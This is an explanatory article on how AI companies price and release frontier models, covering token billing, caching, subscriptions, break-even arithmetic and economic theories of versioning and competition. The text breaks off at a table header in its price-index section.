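# How AI companies price and release their most capable models

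## What a frontier model costs and how it is sold

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each sell one, along with smaller, cheaper models. People use these models through apps such as ChatGPT or Claude, either free or for a monthly fee. Software uses them through an API, an interface that takes in text, returns the model's answer and meters both for billing. Companies do not always sell their strongest model.

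Developing a frontier model costs a very large sum before the company can sell it. Each answer then costs a little more, because it occupies expensive chips for a few seconds or, on a long task, for hours. A company with many users can spread the development cost across all of them, which is a reason to sell its strongest model cheaply and to everyone. But a price close to the cost of answering leaves little to cover development, so the company also has reason to charge more, restrict access, or steer customers towards a smaller model.

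### From training to answers

A language model is a huge set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a passage of text. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are often shorter than a word. In English, a token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*.

The work starts with pretraining. The developer runs vast amounts of text through the model, compares its prediction at each point with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters to make the right token more probable. Thousands of chips do this for weeks or months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computing used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year and the cost of training 3.5-fold. Cheaper computing explains most of the gap. Performance per dollar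 spent on AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023, so five times as much computing a year later would cost about 3.4 times as much (5 ÷ 1.49).

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, such as repairing a faulty program. Automatic tests, a person or another model scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Every attempt, including the bad ones, adds to the computing cost, so the cost rises with both the number and the length of the tasks.

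In distillation, a developer trains a small model to reproduce a large model's outputs. The small model acquires part of the large one's ability and needs far less computing per answer. This lets a company earn money from an expensive model without serving it to everyone. A rival can also use distillation to copy the company's model, by buying answers through the API and training on them.

Inference means running the trained model to produce answers. The chips process the prompt largely in parallel, then generate the answer one token at a time, with one pass through the model for each token. The total arithmetic therefore increases with the size of the model, which determines the work per pass, and with the length of the answer.

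Pretraining, reinforcement learning, distillation, researchers' salaries and failed experiments are fixed costs, which stay the same whether the model serves a thousand people or a billion. Inference for customers is a marginal cost, the cost of serving one more unit of use. The category depends on what the computing is for, so tokens generated as practice attempts during reinforcement learning are a fixed cost, even though producing them takes the same kind of computing as answering customers.

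Marginal cost also depends on whether a company has idle chips. If it does, one more answer costs little more than the electricity. If its chips are full, it must turn away another customer, postpone an experiment or rent more machines. Outsiders can seldom observe marginal cost, but companies occasionally tie a price to it openly. According to Max Woolf's blog post *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 at a fifth less per token than Opus 5 and explained that the new model takes less computing to serve.

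### Billing by the token

API customers pay a list price per million tokens, and the price depends on the type of token. Input tokens are whatever the customer sends, such as the question, attached documents, standing instructions, and descriptions of the tools the model may use. Output tokens are what the model writes, and they usually cost several times as much.

Many models also write reasoning tokens, in which they work towards an answer before giving it. Customers may never see this text, but they pay for it at the output rate; Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists a single output price for "response and reasoning". Hamza Faisal (2026), in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*, calculates the cost of a typical coding request with 20,000 input and 5,000 output tokens. At $4 per million input tokens and $20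 per million output tokens, it costs $0.18. If the model writes another 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the request costs $0.28, though the visible answer is no longer.

Most companies let the customer choose how much reasoning a model does, and this choice can affect the bill more than the price list does. In *99 posts tagged "llm-pricing"*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. With OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the drawing cost him 11.55 cents at the "high" setting and 88.71 cents at "max". Buyers therefore look at cost per task, the total charge for finishing a piece of work, including all tokens and failed attempts.

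Cached tokens are the last type. When a customer sends the same long text again, the system can reuse stored results and skip most of the processing, so the company charges a much lower rate for reading them. Storing the text costs extra. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to keep it for five minutes and twice the input price to keep it for an hour. Reading it back usually costs a tenth of the input price, so the five-minute option pays off on the first reuse, with a total of 1.35 times the input price instead of 2 times for sending the text twice without caching.

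The price also depends on how quickly the customer needs a response. OpenAI takes 40% off GPT-6.2 Astra's standard rate for eligible background requests that can wait eight hours, and charges three times the standard rate for its "Ultrafast" service, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*. A million output tokens from the same model therefore cost from $24 to $120. Large customers also negotiate discounts. The effective price, the average a customer pays per million tokens, can be far from any listed price.

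The table below gives standard list prices for general-purpose models at the start of December 2026, in dollars per million tokens. Nearly all of the prices come from the companies' own pages, including Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Claude Haiku 5.5*. Haiku's cached and output rates come from Willison, who recorded them in November. The prices for Haiku and GPT-6 Luna apply to shorter prompts.

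| Model | Company | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google Cloud | $1.50 | $0.075 | $7.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
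| Gemini 4 Neon | Google Cloud | $3.00 | $0.15 | $15.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google Cloud | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google Cloud | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |

Argon and Carbon doubled in price on December 1. Google Cloud had listed them at $2 and $10 through November 30 and at $4 and $20 afterwards, and Faisal reported that day that the higher rates were in force. On Google's cloud platform, the earlier rate was a promotion that credited customers with half of what they had spent, so one could also say that the effective price doubled while the list price stayed the same. During the promotion, Carbon, the strongest model in the Gemini 4 family, cost less per token than Neon, so a company's more capable models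 do not always cost more.

The most expensive models in the table cost eighty times as much as the cheapest. Restricted models can cost even more. OpenAI charges $20 and $100 for GPT-6 Cyber, which it offers through a trusted-access programme. Among the cheapest models, Willison found that Haiku's rates rise fivefold once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, while Luna's don't change until 272,000. The two have the same headline prices, but a 150,000-token document costs five times as much to process with Haiku.

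In every row, output costs exactly five times as much as input. A dozen models of different sizes, on different chips, probably don't all have costs in that proportion, so the ratio seems to be at least as much a convention as a reflection of computing costs. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its models' parameters for anyone to run, launched its V4 Flash in April 2026 at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output, according to Woolf's timeline, so output cost twice as much as input. The companies in the table differ on cached input, which costs a tenth of the input price on Luna, Haiku and Sonnet, a twentieth on most of the others and a fortieth on Fable 5.2.

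### Subscriptions and free access

Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee for a capped amount of use, instead of paying by usage. On Anthropic's plans for individuals, free users get the Sonnet and Haiku models. The Pro plan adds Opus, but its subscribers must buy usage credits to use Fable. Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable, according to Anthropic. The weekly allowance is five times Pro's on Max and ten times Pro's on Ultra. AI Toolbox, a third-party guide, gives the monthly prices as $20 for Pro, $100 for Max and $200 for Ultra. At those prices, the fee rises in proportion to the allowance, so heavy users get no bulk discount on weekly usage. The two more expensive plans do include Fable in the fee, along with extras such as priority at busy times.

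Under a flat fee, the company earns less per token the more a subscriber uses. Suppose, for illustration, that serving a million tokens costs $2. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and uses two million tokens costs $4 to serve, while one who uses fifteen million costs $30. The plan makes money only if it has enough light users or if usage limits keep heavy users from costing that much.

Companies mostly limit free access to models that are cheap to run. Willison reports that Google's free tier runs on Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and Faisal notes that it excludes Argon and Carbon. Google also lets developers use Gemini 3.7 Flash through its API for free. Companies bear the marginal cost of free use and hope for something else in return, such as future subscribers. The conversations can also be valuable to them. Anthropic, for example, may use conversations on its free and individual paid plans for training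 unless the user opts out.

### The break-even condition

The tension between reach and recovery fits in one line. Let *p* be the effective price per million tokens, *c* the marginal cost per million, *Q* the number of millions of tokens that the model serves before a successor replaces it, and *F* the fixed cost of developing it. The model pays for itself if

(*p* − *c*) × *Q* ≥ *F*.

In a hypothetical example, a model costs $2 billion to develop and serves 10 trillion tokens a day. The company charges $4 per million tokens and spends $2 per million to serve them. The remaining $2 per million adds up to $20 million a day, so the company recovers the development cost in 100 days.

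Suppose a competitor forces the price down from $4 to $3. This cut of a quarter halves the margin, from $2 to $1, so the company clears $10 million a day and needs 200 days to recover the fixed cost. If it replaces the model after 150 days, its total margin will be $3 billion at the $4 price, which is $1 billion more than the fixed cost. At $3 the total will be $1.5 billion, which is $500 million less than the fixed cost.

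A lower price might increase use. To break even within 150 days at $3, the company needs about 13.3 trillion tokens a day, a third more than before. To match its original earnings of $20 million a day, it needs 20 trillion, twice as many, and the chips to serve them. If engineers instead cut the marginal cost of serving to $1, a $3 price again recovers the money in 100 days with no new customers. Anthropic's stated reason for cutting the price of Opus was a saving of this kind, though nobody outside the company can tell how much of it the company passed on.

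The condition simplifies a company's real accounts by assigning the fixed cost to one model. A large model may also supply training data for a smaller one, and the research behind it contributes to the next generation. Free use also complicates the calculation because those tokens have a marginal cost but a price of zero. A model that falls short on its own sales may still have been worth building, and the shortfall is the amount the company has to recover elsewhere.

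### The bill for an agent session

The *p* in that condition is an average over token types, and for some kinds of work it is far below the headline rates. The clearest example is an agent, a model that does a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor and reading the results. At each step, the software resends the whole conversation so far. The system has already processed almost all of it, so cached reads make up most of the tokens.

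Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card from the end of August, lists Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens for input, $50 for output and $1 for cached reads. At those rates, a session of one million tokens with 97% cached reads, 2% fresh input and 1% output would cost $0.97 for the cached reads, $0.20 for the fresh input and $0.50 for the output. The effective price is therefore $1.67 per million tokens.

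With Fable 5.1, input and output prices stayed the same and the price of cached reads fell to $0.25. This reduces the cached part of the bill to about $0.24 and lowers the total by 44%, to about $0.94.

Woolf put the saving from the same price cut at 70 to 75%. He reasoned that cache reads make up 96 to 99% of "total token expenditure" when agents write code, so a 75% cut in their price takes nearly 75% off the total cost. That works only if those percentages are shares of the money rather than of the tokens, because on Fable 5 an output token costs fifty times as much as a cached one. In the session above, cache reads are 97% of the tokens but only 58% of the bill. With fresh input and output in the same two-to-one ratio, token shares of 96 to 99% give savings of 38 to 61%. A 70% saving would require cache reads to be about 93% of the bill, and so about 99.7% of the tokens. Some very long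 sessions may reach that share, but it is a strong assumption for agent work in general.

Other workloads differ much more from Woolf's figure. In Anthropic's worked example of a one-hour coding session, cached reads make up 62% of the tokens and about 4% of the charge. According to figures that Willison reproduced, the testing firm Artificial Analysis spent $2,407 running its benchmark on Gemini 4 Argon in October. Of that, $264 went to cached reads, $815 to reasoning and $897 to cache writes.

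The $1.67 and $0.94 totals exclude cache writes. If the agent stores its 20,000 fresh tokens at Fable 5's five-minute cache-write rate of $12.50 per million, the totals rise to $1.72 and $0.99, and the saving shrinks slightly, to 42%. A pause adds more if it lasts until the cache expires. Storing a 100,000-token conversation again on Fable 5 costs $1.25, whereas reading it from the cache would have cost $0.10.

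The same session also costs different amounts on the two most expensive models in the table. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 for input and $40 for output, but cached reads cost $0.20 on Fable and $0.40 on Astra. The session comes to about $0.75 on Fable and $0.95 on Astra, which is about 25% more.

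## What economic theory says about pricing the strongest model

Once a company has trained a model, the training bill should have no effect on the price. The bill stays the same whatever the company charges, so the best price is the one that brings in the most money above the cost of serving. The model in the break-even example costs $2 per million tokens to serve. If the company expects to sell 4 trillion tokens a day at $6 per million, 10 trillion at $4 or 16 trillion at $3, it would make $20 million a day above serving costs at $4 and $16 million at either of the other prices. It should therefore charge $4, whether it spent $2 billion or $20 billion on training.

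The training cost matters earlier, when the company decides whether to train the model. At $4, the model in the example makes a $3 billion profit before training costs in its 150 days on sale, so it is worth training for $2 billion but not for $4 billion. A company that has already spent the $4 billion should still charge $4, because it would lose $1 billion at that price and more at $3 or $6.

Varian (1997), in *Versioning Information Goods*, made a similar argument about products such as software, which cost a lot to create and very little to copy. He concluded that sellers should base prices on what buyers will pay, not on costs. AI models fit this description less well than software because the cost of serving them sets a minimum price.

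### Identical products

The price buyers will pay for a model depends on their alternatives. Suppose two companies sell identical models that cost $2 to serve, and customers always choose the cheaper one. If one company charges $4, the other can charge $3.99 and take every customer. The first company then does better by charging $3.98 than by selling nothing, and the undercutting continues until the price reaches $2. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and it takes only two companies. At $2, neither company recovers any of its training cost, so a company that expects an identical rival has no reason to train the model.

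When two companies with equally good models compete on price, the price stops falling at the higher of their serving costs. Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, give an example of two providers whose answers are equally good. The first charges $0.06 per token and spends $0.01, while the second charges $0.07 and spends $0.04. A customer who picks the cheaper one pays $0.06. If the providers competed on price, the customer could pay as little as $0.04, since the second would lose money below that. The first would still keep $0.03 per token. A company with lower serving costs can therefore recover some fixed costs even when its model is no better than anyone else's.

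Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, come closest to this case because several hosts can sell the same model. The hosts still differ in speed and reliability. Since they didn't pay to train the model, they can stay in business at prices too low to cover the developer's training costs.

### Quality, switching costs and scarce chips

A company with a better model can charge more than its rival, up to the value that customers place on the difference. That value varies by customer. Semafor's *Why companies are penny pinching on tokens* judged that a 10% to 20% edge in performance was worth the extra cost for faster-moving companies, "but maybe not for older, slower ones". A smaller model can also make up some of the difference by writing more reasoning tokens, as *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out. If it costs a fifth as much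 per token and needs three times as many tokens to reach the same answer, it is still 40% cheaper.

Switching costs protect a company even when its model is no better than a rival's. A customer that has built prompts, tools and tests around one model has to redo some of that work to move. Suppose moving costs $30,000 and the customer plans to buy 30 billion tokens. That is $1 per million tokens, so the current supplier can charge up to that much more than an equally good rival. For a customer planning to buy 3 trillion tokens, the same $30,000 is one cent per million. The largest customers are therefore the least tied to their supplier, unless the cost of moving grows in line with use.

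Undercutting also requires enough chips to serve the customers it attracts. If 100 customers would buy at a price equal to the cost of serving them, but two companies can serve only 30 each, the price rises until only 60 customers still want to buy. Neither company gains by cutting its price, because its chips are already fully used. The price can stay well above cost until somebody adds capacity.

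When its chips are fully used, a seller can also earn more from a smaller model. In an hour, a group of chips might produce either 1 million tokens from a strong model, at a margin of $30 per million, or 20 million from a small one, at a margin of $2 per million. The small model would then earn $40 and the strong one $30. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) models a seller that chooses a model tier, a token cap and a price for each request without knowing how long the answer will be. If the seller accepts too many long requests early on, it may have to turn away later customers who would have paid more. It can therefore make sense to cap usage even when the revenue from it exceeds the cost of serving it. Fast Company Middle East's *AI companies are tightening token limits* describes OpenAI and Anthropic restraining heavy users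 when computing capacity was short.

### When an early low price pays

Switching costs give a company a reason to sell cheaply at first. Suppose it loses $20 on an introductory offer to each new user and then earns $5 a month from each one who stays. If 90% of the remaining users stay from one month to the next, it can expect to earn $50 per new user, which more than covers the $20. If 60% stay, it can expect only $12.50 and loses money on the offer.

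The calculation also depends on rivals. If all the remaining users leave for a better model after six months, even the company with 90% retention earns only about $23 per new user, barely more than the offer cost. If several companies expect to earn $50 from each new user, each can spend up to $50 to attract one, and competition pushes their offers towards that amount. The early discounts then offset what customers later overpay, leaving little to pay for training.

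A low price can be profitable for other reasons. Buyers often can't judge a model until they have used it. Wei and Nault, in *Experience Information Goods*, analyse a monopolist that sells weaker versions of such a product so that buyers can learn its quality and then upgrade. A company therefore has a reason to offer a small model cheaply, but only if the small model is good enough to give users an idea of the larger one. Early users can also supply training data. Mahmood (2024), in *Pricing and Competition for Generative AI*, calls this a flywheel, because a product's price affects how much data its maker can collect to improve it.

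The company also has to learn, because it can see whether customers buy but not how useful they found the answers. *Cold-Start Pricing of LLM Services under Two-Sided Learning* (2026) models a seller and users who learn at the same time. It measures the seller's regret, the profit lost by not knowing the best prices from the start. If serving is always profitable, the lowest worst-case regret that a pricing method can guarantee grows with the cube root of the selling period's length. A period eight times as long only doubles the total loss, so the average loss over time falls to a quarter. This suits a long-lived product better than one the company will replace in a few months.

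The price alone doesn't show why Google launched Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon at half price. The discount looks like an investment in future customers, but a company with idle chips might have offered the same one just to put them to use.

### Selling weaker and stronger versions

A company would like to charge each customer the most that customer would pay, but customers have no reason to reveal the amount. It can instead use versioning, which means selling products of different quality at different prices and letting customers choose among them. Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Versioning*, give an example with 40 impatient customers and 60 patient ones, in which the seller separates the two groups by charging more for quick delivery. They note that the same principles apply to other differences in quality.

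AI companies sell speed in this way too. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) models a monopolist whose customers differ in how much they are willing to pay, how many tasks they have and how much they need speed. These customers gain nothing by misstating their need for speed, because the speed most profitable for the company to give them is also the one they prefer. The company can therefore post a price for each speed and let them choose.

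Sometimes a manufacturer pays extra to make a product worse. In 1990 IBM introduced a cheaper laser printer that ran at half the speed of its standard one. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), the printers were identical except for a few extra chips that slowed the cheaper one. Deneckere and McAfee (1996) collected many such cases in *Damaged Goods* and showed that the practice can be a Pareto improvement, meaning some people gain and nobody loses.

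A small language model creates the same pricing problem as a damaged good, although it isn't quite one because it costs less to serve. Suppose half of a company's customers are programmers and half are casual users. Its strong model is worth $100 to a programmer and $20 to a casual user, and costs $10 to serve. Its weak model is worth $30 to a programmer and $18 to a casual user, and costs $1 to serve.

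If the company sells only the strong model, its best price is $100. Only programmers buy, and the company earns $90 per pair of customers. If it also sells the weak model to casual users at $18, programmers could buy that instead and gain $12 ($30 − $18). They will buy the strong model only if it leaves them at least as well off, so its price can't exceed $88 ($100 − $12). The company then earns $78 from the programmer and $17 from the casual user, or $95 in total. The programmer saves $12 and the casual user is no worse off, so this is a Pareto improvement of the kind Deneckere and McAfee describe.

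Now suppose the weak model gets better at programming, and programmers value it at $40 while casual users still value it at $18. Programmers would gain $22 by buying it at $18, so the strong model can't be priced above $78. Selling both earns $68 + $17 = $85. The company earned more by selling only the strong model, so a monopolist would withhold the improved weak model.

| Situation | Price of strong model | Price of weak model | Company's profit per pair |
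|---|---|---|---|
| Company sells only the strong model | $100 | not sold | $90 |
| Company sells both; programmers value the weak one at $30 | $88 | $18 | $95 |
| Company sells both; programmers value the weak one at $40 | $78 | $18 | $85 |
| Rival sells the improved weak model at cost | $61 | $1 | $51 |

For each extra dollar of value that programmers see in the weak model, the company has to charge a dollar less for the strong one. Selling both models is no longer worthwhile once programmers value the weak one above $35. An extra dollar of value to casual users adds $2 to profit, because the company can raise both prices by a dollar. In this example, the company would therefore want the weak model to improve at everything except programming.

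The decision to withhold the small model also depends on the assumption that there are as many casual users as programmers. With two casual users for every programmer, selling both models earns $68 + $34 = $102, compared with $90 for the strong one alone. A company with a huge consumer audience has less reason to hold back a good small model than a company that sells mainly to programmers.

Versioning works here because the weak model has 30% of the strong model's value to programmers but 90% to casual users. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) discusses products such as a Sharp DVD player that was sold in two versions, one with a control hidden. The paper shows that if an inferior version is worth the same proportion of the full product to everyone, selling it doesn't raise profit unless it saves on costs. If the weak model in the example above were worth 30% of the strong one to everyone,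 selling it wouldn't raise profit even with the cost saving. Casual users would pay $6 for it and the strong model's price would fall to $76, for a profit of $71.

Competition removes a company's reason to withhold its own weak model. If a rival sells the improved weak model at its cost of $1, a programmer can gain $39 by buying it, so the company can't charge more than $61 for the strong model. It then earns $51, which is the strong model's extra value to programmers, $60, minus the extra cost of serving it, $9. If training cost $70 per pair of customers, a monopolist would train the strong model, but a company that foresaw this rival wouldn't. Once the strong model exists, though, customers are much better off with the rival. Programmers gain $39 and casual users $17, whereas both gain nothing when a monopolist withholds the weak model.

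### Menus for many kinds of customer

*The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) extends versioning from two kinds of customer to a continuous range. The seller is a monopolist that has already trained its model. Customers have many tasks and know what accuracy on each is worth to them, while the seller knows only how these values vary across customers. Input tokens, output tokens and fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own data) all improve accuracy, with diminishing returns. The seller's cost per token is fixed for each type of token.

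In principle, the seller has to deal with an endless variety of customers. But under Cobb-Douglas production, a standard formula for combining inputs, a single number θ describes each one. For a customer with *s* tasks, measured as a share of the largest possible number, each worth *w*,

θ = *w* × *s*^(1 − α − β),

where α and β measure how strongly accuracy responds to input and output tokens. If both are 1/4, θ is *w* times the square root of *s*. A customer with a quarter as many tasks, each worth twice as much, then has the same θ and chooses the same plan.

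The seller's best strategy is a menu of plans, each with an upfront fee and a price per token. Within a plan, every type of token has the same percentage markup over cost. In the paper's example, *w* and *s* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller charges 2θ/(3θ − 1) times cost for tokens. A customer with θ = 1/2 pays twice cost and a fee of about 0.08, in the model's arbitrary money units. The most valuable customer, with θ = 1, pays exactly cost and a fee of about 0.71. The paper's abstract mentions "higher markups for more intensive users", but in the derivation these users have a lower markup per token and a higher fee. The high token price on the small plan is meant to stop big customers from choosing it, like the weak model's limitations in the earlier example.

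Customers with θ below 1/3 get nothing. In the example they make up five-ninths of the market, and each would pay more for a small amount of service than it costs to provide. The seller excludes them because a plan cheap enough for them would also attract customers who now pay more. The economic model omits the benefits that lead AI companies to serve people who pay nothing.

*Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025, revised March 2026) describes the best menu as a set of committed-spend contracts. Customers pay for a budget and use it to buy tokens at marginal cost. The seller makes its profit on the budget, much as a subscription company does on its monthly fee.

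In slides on the work, Bergemann and colleagues also compare a leading company with a group of open-source providers that sell at marginal cost. The open model is cheaper to run, but the leader's model benefits more from fine-tuning. In the version they solve, the open model doesn't benefit at all. Customers with low θ use only open models. Those with high θ use only the leader's model, and buy as many tokens as they would if open models didn't exist. The leader sells customers in between just enough tokens that they have no reason to buy open-model tokens as well, so open models affect the leader even where nobody buys them. Any of these groups can be empty, depending on the costs and on how customers vary.

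### Competition over tasks

Mahmood studies two companies that each set a single price across all tasks. Customers keep prompting a model until they get a satisfactory answer, so they care about the price per attempt divided by the chance of success. A model that costs $4 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $5 per success on average, as does one that costs $2 and succeeds 40% of the time. On a harder task, where their success rates are 60% and 10%, the $4 model costs $6.67 per success and the $2 model costs $20. The stronger model can therefore cost less per success on difficult tasks but more on easy ones.

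One company releases its model first and sets a price. A latecomer sees that price and sets its own, and neither company can change its price afterwards. Suppose the early company charges $10, and customers buy one unit for coding and one for writing at any price. The latecomer's model is twice as likely as the early one to succeed at coding and 1.5 times as likely at writing. The latecomer can charge $20 and win only coding, or charge $15 and win both. It earns $20 from coding alone and $30 from both, so it takes the whole market. If the early company halves its price, the latecomer's possible prices and revenues halve too, so it makes the same choice. If the latecomer's model is only 0.8 times as likely to succeed at writing, it has to charge $8 to win both tasks and would earn $16. It would earn more by charging $20 for coding, so it leaves writing to the early company.

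The outcome in Mahmood's model depends on how much the companies' relative performance varies between tasks, not on which company's AI is better overall. A latecomer that is half as good at coding and 0.4 times as good at writing can also win every customer by charging $4. Mahmood concludes that a company expecting competitors should wait to release its AI until it is good enough. This conclusion depends heavily on prices being fixed. If the early company could respond, it would cut its price and keep some customers. The companies also maximise revenue, not profit, so the model ignores the cost of serving customers, which might make a $4 price impossible.

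### An auction for answers

Rontogiannis and colleagues design a platform on which providers bid for a customer's queries. The platform scores the answers to learn which providers are good enough, and sends most queries to the cheapest of these. It pays the winner an amount based on the next-lowest bid. Because a provider's bid affects only whether it wins, the provider has no reason to bid above its estimated cost. They prove that the average payment approaches the second-lowest cost among qualified providers.

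They tested the platform on recorded answers from small Llama and Qwen models, with 70,000 simulated queries in each of 30 runs. On GPQA (graduate-level science questions), two of four providers were good enough and had similar costs. By the end, the customer paid 10% more than the winner's cost and 12% less than its list price, leaving aside queries used to explore other providers. On GSM8K (school mathematics problems), three of nine were good enough, but one had much lower costs than the others. The customer paid 71% more than the winner's cost and 37% more than its list price. A company with much lower costs can therefore keep a large margin even when several companies compete.

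The researchers assumed that every provider's list price was 25% above its cost, so the experiment can't show real margins. It also used tasks whose answers a computer can check. The cheapest qualified provider became the most frequent choice only after about 10,000 queries on GSM8K and 30,000 on GPQA. That many queries is practical for a company processing the same kind of request all day, but not for someone with a single difficult project.

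### Predictions and omissions

Many of these predictions concern the margin between price and cost, but outsiders usually see only the price. Hosts of the same open-weight model allow a fairly direct test, because the price should approach the second-cheapest host's cost, which an engineer can estimate from the hardware. Release dates allow another test, since the price the leader can charge should fall soon after a rival launches a good cheap model, even if the leader's own costs haven't changed. A drop at that time would be better evidence than a general decline in prices, which cheaper computing could also explain.

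It is harder to test whether sunk costs affect prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that a model with a 1% higher training cost has a price about 0.43% higher. This could happen even if companies don't pass on their training costs, because more expensive training usually produces a more capable model, which customers will pay more for, and often a larger one, which costs more to serve. A proper test would compare models with similar abilities and serving costs but different training costs. The same paper finds that prices fell faster for economy and mid-tier models than for flagships, as one would expect if more companies can match the cheaper models.

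The theory predicts equal markups on every type of token. If that is right, Anthropic's cost of cached reads on Fable 5.1 should have fallen by about as much as the price, relative to its other costs, when it cut the price of cached reads alone. Only Anthropic can check whether it did. If the cost fell by less, the company may have been giving agents a discount, and so charging by type of work. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, a seller that can't control how customers divide their tokens between tasks loses around 10% of its profit.

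The largest omission is how quickly companies replace their products. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, find frequent turnover among the leading models. In the programmer example, the company earns $51 only while its strong model stays ahead. If that is a monthly profit and training costs $300 per pair of customers, the lead has to last about six months to recover the training cost. Bergemann and colleagues leave investment incentives to future work, and Mahmood takes both models as given, so neither paper shows how low prices affect the next generation.

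Economists have studied the two decisions together in other industries. In *Does AMD spur Intel to innovate more?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) modelled competition between the two chipmakers, with prices and research spending that change over time. Buyers in the model expect chips to get better and cheaper, and demand depends on which chips people already own. The model would need changes to fit the AI market, because customers use up tokens and have no old supply that competes with new ones. The nearest equivalents to an old chip are probably the software a customer has built around an AI model and any spending the customer has committed in advance.

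The three formal models also leave out limited chip capacity and distillation. If a rival can distil the strong model into the $40 weak one, selling the strong model today reduces future profit from $90 to $51 per pair. A company that expects this might charge more, limit access or delay the release, even though each sale is profitable on its own.

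## What price lists and price indexes show

The price of a model can be measured in at least four ways, and in 2026 the four measures moved at very different speeds.

### Four measures of price

The list price is the easiest to collect, but it can mislead. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 at $2 per million input tokens, a third less than Sonnet 4.6. It also changed the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and the new one usually produces more tokens from the same text. Willison found that the English text of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights used 42% more tokens, so it cost about 5% less to send. The Mandarin version used almost the same number of tokens as before, so it cost about a third less. A list price also may not reflect everything the customer gives up. Meta charged $1.25 for input and $4.25 for output on Muse Spark 1.2, but $0.10 and $0.20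 if the customer let Meta use the data to improve its products.

The price at a fixed level of capability is the least a customer can pay for a model that reaches a given score on a test. It can fall even if no company cuts its prices, because a new small model may match an old large one for less money.

The effective price falls when customers move to smaller models or reuse more cached text, even if every list price stays the same.

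Cost per task also depends on how many tokens a model needs and how often it fails. Suppose a model costs $10 per million output tokens, uses 200,000 of them on each attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. Ignoring the cost of input tokens, each attempt costs $2 and each success costs $2.50 on average ($2 ÷ 0.8). A second model costs $2 per million output tokens, uses 900,000 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time. Each attempt costs $1.80 and each success costs $3 on average, so the model with the much lower list price costs more per success. This assumes that the customer can recognise a failure for free and try again. If checking each attempt takes $1 of labour, a success costs $3.75 with the first model and $4.67 with the second.

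Real models differ by similar amounts. For short prompts, Meta's Muse Ember has the same input and output prices as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. In tests by Artificial Analysis that Willison reproduced in November, with each model at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, a task cost about 10 cents on Luna, 12 cents on Ember and 25 cents on Haiku. Ember and Haiku scored nearly the same, and Luna scored about a third lower.

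### The price of a fixed level of capability

Epoch AI's 2025 study of inference prices covers six benchmarks, or standard tests. For each one, the researchers took the score of a well-known model and found the successively cheaper models that matched or beat it. They then fitted a trend in which the price falls by the same factor every year. The estimated factor ranges from 9 to 900, depending on the test and the score.

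One of the tests, GPQA Diamond, is a set of difficult science questions. GPT-4 scored 33% on it in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens, averaged over input and output. In December 2024 a small Microsoft model, Phi 4, scored 53% and cost $0.12. The fitted trend is a 40-fold price decline per year, while a calculation from only the first and last prices gives a decline of about 27-fold per year. The decline was uneven. The lowest price for GPT-4's score fell from $6 to $0.13 in eleven weeks in early 2024, then by one more cent over the next seven months.

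The 900-fold estimate appears to be for matching GPT-4o on the same questions. That price fell 62-fold between May and December 2024, from $7.50 to $0.12, and the trend is based on four models. A 900-fold drop in a year would have required the price to keep falling at the same pace, to less than one cent. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest declines are the most recent and may not persist. The slowest declines, about ninefold a year, were for matching the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

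These are prices per token, so they flatter a cheap model that writes far more than an expensive one. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by calculating the cost of running a whole test. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider offered, which they recovered from archived web pages from April 2024 to October 2025. They then estimated

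log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time,

where logit(score) is the logarithm of score ÷ (1 − score). This transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the cost changes for models with the same score. The main estimates leave out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one.

| Test | Annual decline, all models | 90% interval | Annual decline, open-weight models | 90% interval |
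|---|---|---|---|---|
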